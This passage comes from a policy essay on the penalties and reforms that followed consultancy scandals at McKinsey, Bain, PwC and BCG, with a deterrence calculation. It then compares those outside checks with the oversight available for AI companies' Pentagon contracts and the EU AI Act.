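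Companies have safer ways to reach a similar result. Each can publish its own limits and stick to them, because the law generally lets a company choose its customers if it decides alone. They can also lobby Congress together for a ban, since the First Amendment protects joint lobbying even by competitors. And they could help a government standards body set reliability tests that any model must pass before it controls a weapon. The Pentagon would still decide whether to adopt the tests, so the companies could not use them to keep a smaller rival out of the market.

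Suppliers should be cautious about refusing jointly for democratic as well as legal reasons. The strongest defence of Anthropic's refusal was that the Pentagon could buy from another company, which it could not do if a joint refusal succeeded. A handful of executives would then decide what the armed forces could have, which is roughly what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. If all the leading suppliers think a use is too dangerous to sell, they should give Congress their evidence and ask it to pass a law, which could bind the companies that would otherwise take the contract.

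## What penalties and reforms changed

Advisory firms have repaid fees, paid fines and lost government work over the jobs described so far, and most rewrote their rules afterwards. The payments are fairly easy to add up, but it is much harder to tell whether the new rules have stopped any bad work, because outsiders seldom hear about the jobs a firm turns down.

### What each firm lost

McKinsey paid the most. To settle the federal case over Purdue Pharma, it gave up all the money the opioid maker had paid it for 75 engagements and paid several times that sum in penalties and damages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* calls this the first time prosecutors held a management consultancy criminally responsible for advice that led to a client's crime. McKinsey had already settled with state attorneys general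 for $573 million in February 2021, according to Quartz.

The South African penalty was lighter. McKinsey repaid all its revenue from contracts that the bribery might have tainted, including $63 million to Transnet in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *McKinsey & Company Africa to Pay Over $122M in Connection with Bribery* records a 35 per cent reduction in the fine, from about $189 million to $122.85 million, partly for cooperating with investigators.

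Bain repaid its fees from the South African tax agency in 2018, but it lost more from work it could no longer bid for. In August 2022 the British government barred it from central government contracts for three years, after pressure from Peter Hain, a Labour peer who had campaigned against apartheid. The BBC's *Bain consultancy banned from government work over 'misconduct'* reports that Bain had won British government contracts worth up to £63 million since 2018. The ban ran from January 2022, according to AFP's *UK bans US-based Bain for state capture involvement*, so only about 29 months of it remained. At its earlier rate, Bain would have won up to £33 million of work in that time, about four times its fees from the tax agency.

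South Africa banned Bain some weeks after Britain did, although the Nugent Commission had reported in 2018. An opinion article in Daily Maverick credits pressure from abroad for the ban. Bain's South African company is on the National Treasury's list of barred suppliers until September 2032. Bain said there was no evidence of corrupt or fraudulent practices and called the ban "fundamentally flawed", according to Engineering News' *Bain asks Treasury to overturn public work ban*.

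The ban's direct cost is disputed. Bain said it had earned R196 million (roughly £10 million) from South African government contracts in ten years, according to *Consultancy group Bain to pay the piper as SA follows UK*. Hain estimated £100 million, and the gap may depend on whether partly state-owned companies count. If Bain's figure is right, the state was a modest client, yet Bain closed its South African consulting business in July 2025. Private clients may also have been avoiding the firm.

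According to the Department of Finance, PwC Australia's federal contracts fell from 188, worth A$506.7 million, when the tax leaks became public in January 2023, to three, worth A$11.6 million, by June 2025. But by then PwC had sold its government consulting arm, for A$1 according to NBR's *Ban on PwC Australia government work could be lifted*, to a buyer that renamed it Scyne Advisory. The department expected Scyne to take over most of PwC's dealings with the government. Many of the consultants presumably kept their clients, though PwC's partners lost the business.

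The department insisted that its 15-month pause on PwC's bids was not a ban and was not meant to punish the firm. The Australian Greens objected when the department ended the pause in July 2025 (*Greens outraged by Government's decision to green light PwC*, 2025). The Department of Finance's briefing *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026) reports that PwC had won no competitive tender since then and was unlikely to win much work for four years. The main reason is that PwC promised Scyne's buyer not to compete for general government work until November 2028.

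BCG faced no fine or government ban over Gaza, although it gave up its fee, according to Consulting.us' *BCG says staff dodged risk controls in performing Gaza work* (2025). None of the UN agencies and charities that Worley questioned for The New Humanitarian would break with BCG outright. Save the Children suspended its relationship until BCG finished investigating, and the World Food Programme began a review. The World Health Organization still had a $4.3 million contract with BCG pending. BCG did not publish its full findings, so clients waiting for them had to rely on a summary unless the firm shared more privately.

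BCG also faced mild consequences for the Angolan bribes. It had reported itself, and in 2024 the US Justice Department declined to prosecute on condition that BCG hand over its $14.4 million profit from the scheme.

| Case | Earned | Repaid | Fines and settlements | Bans and lost work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, South Africa | $85 million profit | All revenue from possibly tainted contracts | $122.85 million | Stopped work for state companies by its own choice | U.S. Department of Justice |
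| McKinsey, Purdue | $93 million in fees | All of it | $557 million in the federal settlement, $573 million to states | No work on selling controlled substances for five years | U.S. Department of Justice, Quartz |
| Bain, South African tax agency | More than R160 million in fees | All of it, with interest | None announced | Three years in Britain, ten in South Africa | BBC, National Treasury |
| PwC Australia, tax leaks | Tax-advice fees, total unclear | Unclear | Orders on training and reporting | No federal bids for 15 months, no general government work until 2028 | Department of Finance |
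| BCG, Gaza | Nothing, after planning to bill about $4 million | Cancelled its invoice | None | Some charities paused work | Consulting.us, Worley |
| BCG, Angola | $14.4 million profit | All of it | None | None announced | US Justice Department's 2024 letter |

### Whether the penalties would deter a firm

A firm that judged a corrupt job purely by the money would expect to keep the profit if undetected, and to lose it and pay a penalty if caught. With McKinsey's South African profit of $85 million and penalty of $123 million, the expected gain in millions of dollars would be 85 × (1 − p) − 123 × p, or 85 − 208p, where p is the chance of getting caught. That gain falls to zero when p is about 41 per cent. McKinsey actually did somewhat worse than this, because it repaid its revenue and so also lost what it had spent on staff.

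The best available estimate of p is much lower than 41 per cent. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 US enforcement actions for foreign bribery against listed companies from 1978 to May 2013. They estimated that a company paying bribes had a 6.4 per cent chance of facing enforcement. The paper seems to mean the overall chance, but Karpoff and colleagues, in a summary for a New York University blog, call it the chance "in any given year". A yearly chance of 6.4 per cent would compound to 28 per cent over a five-year scheme like McKinsey's.

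The table shows both readings. Its last column assumes that exposure also drives away clients who would have brought in $200 million of profit, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected gain | Expected gain if clients also leave |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 per cent | $72 million | $59 million |
| 21 per cent | $41 million | About zero |
| 28 per cent | $27 million | −$29 million |
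| 41 per cent | About zero | −$82 million |
| 60 per cent | −$40 million | −$160 million |

If the chance of getting caught is 6.4 per cent, a firm would have to expect to lose about $1.1 billion in profit from other clients before the job became unprofitable. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies caught only for bribery suffered almost no lasting damage to their reputation. They calculated that penalties would have to rise to 8.3 times their level, or the chance of getting caught to 52.8 per cent, before the average bribe stopped being worthwhile. But they studied listed companies, many of them in oil, drugs and heavy manufacturing. A consultancy depends more directly on trust, so exposure may do more damage to its reputation.

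The Purdue penalties were large enough to make the work unprofitable. McKinsey paid $1,223 million in all, including its $93 million in fees. Even if the whole fee had been profit, a chance of about 8 per cent of having to pay that total would have wiped out the expected gain. But nobody at McKinsey could have expected such a penalty in 2013, when no consultancy had ever faced one. Future partners can expect it, so the settlement may deter similar work, although it came too late to affect the work for Purdue.

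Fines also deter a firm less than they would a single owner, because the partners who earn the fees may have retired before the firm is fined. McKinsey gave its "turbocharge" advice in 2013 and reached the federal settlement in 2024. Prison is a more personal threat, but Karpoff and colleagues counted only 31 people imprisoned in their cases, for an average of about 15 months.

A ban on a firm also does not cover staff who move to another one. *Unaccountable 00048* (Marchant and Ntuli, 2026) reports that several members of Bain's tax-agency team moved to BCG soon after the full extent of Bain's role became public. Some of them may have done nothing wrong, and barring every junior consultant would be unfair. But a government that bans Bain could still hire some of the same people through BCG. Australia did somewhat better by penalizing individuals. Its tax board cancelled the registration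 of PwC's former chief executive, Tom Seymour, for four years, although two of the three partners it privately cautioned still worked at the firm.

### McKinsey after its 2019 policy

Kevin Sneader promised stricter client selection. He also conceded, in a letter to staff published by Fortune (2019), that McKinsey's traditional secrecy now looked "evasive", and he proposed an annual report on what the firm does. Two years later, he lost a vote among about 650 senior partners on whether to give him a second term. Ethical Systems' *The Real Test for McKinsey After Rejecting CEO Kevin Sneader* notes that McKinsey had not turned down a sitting leader in 40 years.

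The vote came weeks after the opioid settlement with the states. Some partners, especially outside the United States, reportedly thought Sneader had apologised too fully and paid too much. If so, they were objecting to the cost of past work, and the vote is weaker evidence of how they viewed the new client rules. Bob Sternfels, who replaced him, kept the rules. According to a press report reposted by Today in the Markets, the firm spent $700 million on risk and compliance under Sneader and Sternfels, and some senior partners resented the extra oversight.

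McKinsey stopped advising on opioids in 2019, stopped serving the Russian state after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and later gave up generative AI consulting in mainland China. Each exit followed outside pressure, such as lawsuits, a war or scrutiny in Washington. McKinsey kept serving Neom and Saudi Aramco, which its rule on police and defence bodies allows. The American government has not stopped hiring McKinsey, although The Lever reported that the firm's federal contracts had shrunk.

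The clearest case of lasting caution is South Africa, where McKinsey stopped working for state companies in 2017 and had not returned eight years later. Bloomberg's *McKinsey says recovery from South Africa scandals to take years* (2025) quotes Adolf Makgatho, who runs the South African office, saying the firm would wait until it was confident in its risk controls. McKinsey also lost private clients during the scandal and moved staff abroad, but by 2025 some of those clients were returning. Even its free work on South Africa's G20 meetings that year drew sharp criticism from the president's office.

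This caution could mean that the reforms worked, or that McKinsey knows how badly another South African scandal would hurt it. Either is useful, but the second depends on people remembering the last scandal, and a client-acceptance policy is also supposed to work in countries where nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What would show that screening works

McKinsey says its risk teams and client service risk committee review thousands of possible jobs a year, and that the committee declines work that fails the firm's standards. The firm doesn't publish how often it refuses work. Outsiders hear about a few refusals when a leader mentions them, as Sneader did with the Saudi ministries, but otherwise see only the jobs that went wrong.

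The lack of a big new scandal at McKinsey doesn't show that its reforms worked, because such cases take years to surface. Bain's work at the tax agency began in 2015 and reached a public inquiry in 2018. PwC's leaks took about seven years to become public. McKinsey began bribing South African officials in 2012 and admitted it in 2024. If a firm had broken its 2019 policy in 2023, the public might well not know yet.

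Records can also be destroyed, and both of McKinsey's US criminal cases involved a senior partner deleting documents. In July 2018 Martin Elling, who worked on the Purdue account, emailed a colleague about consulting the risk committee and wondered about "eliminating all our documents and emails". He later agreed to plead guilty to destroying records.

A refusal rate would help, but it would be easy to misread. If McKinsey refused 50 of 5,000 cases, the reviewers might be too lenient, or partners might have learned not to propose clients they expected the committee to reject. It would be more informative to know how often senior leaders overrule their risk staff, and how often an approved job ends early because of something the review should have caught.

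A firm could also test its reviewers by disguising old scandals as new proposals, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the disguised ones the reviewers stop. Bain's SARS plan would make a good test because the warning signs were in the proposal. The Gaza project would be a harder test because the partners misdescribed it, so a reviewer would catch it only by checking their account with someone else.

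The Purdue settlement includes something close to an outside test. Under an agreement with the US health department's inspector general, an independent expert will review a sample of McKinsey's engagements for certain health-care clients, including the advice itself. No similar review covers its government clients in other fields. McKinsey does publish the annual report Sneader proposed, but outside accountants checked only the emissions, renewable energy use and some of the charitable contributions in its *Sustainable and inclusive growth disclosure report* (2025). McKinsey keeps confidential how it pays its leaders, although partner pay is one of the main reasons to doubt a partner's judgement of a client.

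### Who caught the consultants

Most of these cases came to light through reporters, whistleblowers, public inquiries and regulators. The main exception was BCG, which reported itself over Angola, but it did so to prosecutors who could punish it for keeping quiet. People who spoke up sometimes suffered serious consequences. Athol Williams, a former Bain employee who testified to the State Capture Commission, left South Africa because he feared for his life.

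Governments have been slower to build permanent checks. Grange (2026) reported in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report* that South Africa still had no independent anti-corruption agency for public procurement four years after the State Capture Commission reported. In October the government lost a court case over public procurement. Sithole (2026) noted in *Government's loss in public procurement case may herald law-making paralysis* that when a law is struck down because parliament neglected the basics, the process has to start again.

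Australia relied more on firms reporting themselves. Its supplier code, introduced in July 2024, expects suppliers to discourage and report breaches. Nobody reported any in the first year, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement*. KPMG was investigating its whistleblower's claims that year, but those claims concerned private clients, so the code may not have required a report. Still, it is hard to believe that none of the government's suppliers breached the code all year.

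Senator Barbara Pocock introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require formal debarment (exclusion from public contracts) for seriously unethical suppliers. The Department of Finance told the Senate committee that it saw problems with the bill and already had ways to manage such firms. A negotiated pause is quicker than a contested ban, as Bain's long legal fight over its ban shows, but a firm can agree to a pause without a formal finding that it did wrong.

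### The same checks on AI companies

Reporters have been effective against AI companies when they can get information. Disclosures from the Guardian's sources led Microsoft to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and the Intercept obtained the Pentagon's 2025 contracts through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Such lawsuits are limited because officials can black out anything they classify, and the law covers the government's records, not the company's. They can still reveal a lot about unclassified dealings. The briefing on PwC's failure to win new work is public only because of an Australian freedom-of-information request.

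The type of contract the Pentagon uses can also hide a deal from the public. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*, investigated the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. The firm received a $67 million deal soon after George Kollitides, a private-equity executive with ties to a related company, took a senior Pentagon job. It then received a $281 million contract, without competition, to work with his office. Both deals seem to have been other transaction agreements, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's in 2025. These agreements also let the Pentagon avoid public disclosure rules. Kollitides left the related company after ProPublica began looking into his finances, so the press had some effect, but only after the contracts were signed.

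Letters from senators are a weaker tool. By July 2026 Warren had asked the Pentagon twice about its classified AI deals and still had no meaningful detail on the terms. She wanted to know whether the eight suppliers got narrower wording than the department had offered Anthropic, and why it chose Reflection, a company that had not publicly released a model. In its announcement, the department reported that 1.3 million employees had sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. Like McKinsey's count of thousands of reviews, this figure measures activity, not how often something went wrong.

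A subpoena has more force than a letter. Senate subpoenas got the heads of McKinsey and BCG to testify about Saudi Arabia, although the firms did not hand over everything the senators wanted. BCG also gave a British committee a timeline of its Gaza work after only a written request, perhaps because it badly needed to repair its reputation. The Pentagon has no such need, and a senator in the minority usually cannot issue a subpoena alone.

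Prosecution may be the check that carries over least well to AI companies. Prosecutors could pursue McKinsey because bribery and misleading drug marketing are crimes, and because the firm knew enough about both to share the blame. An AI company that bribed an official would face the same bribery law. But a government that uses a model for surveillance its own law permits commits no crime at home that the supplier could share. Where a use is illegal, a supplier that cannot see it can plausibly deny knowing about it. The law therefore gives an AI company little reason to ask for better access to military logs.

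Britain excluded Bain from government contracts for misconduct, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a refusal, citing the safety of military operations. No AI company has yet lost American defence work for agreeing to something it should have refused.

Congress could close some of the gaps that the contracts leave. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The law would have limited these agencies whichever company they bought from, with the authority of elected representatives behind it.

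The European Union has a much broader law, the AI Act of 2024. It requires companies to document their general-purpose models and assess the most powerful ones for serious risks, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Consultancies face no comparable law. But the Act exempts AI that public bodies or private companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption has a democratic rationale, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and their parliaments.

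The Act also applies mainly to AI that companies sell or people use within the Union, so it does not cover an Emirati ministry using ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi. If a European army bought a general-purpose model, the company would keep its duties as the model's maker, but the Act would not govern how the army used it. National law and the laws of war would still apply, and the army's own lawyers, the courts and any members of parliament with security clearance would be largely responsible for enforcing them.
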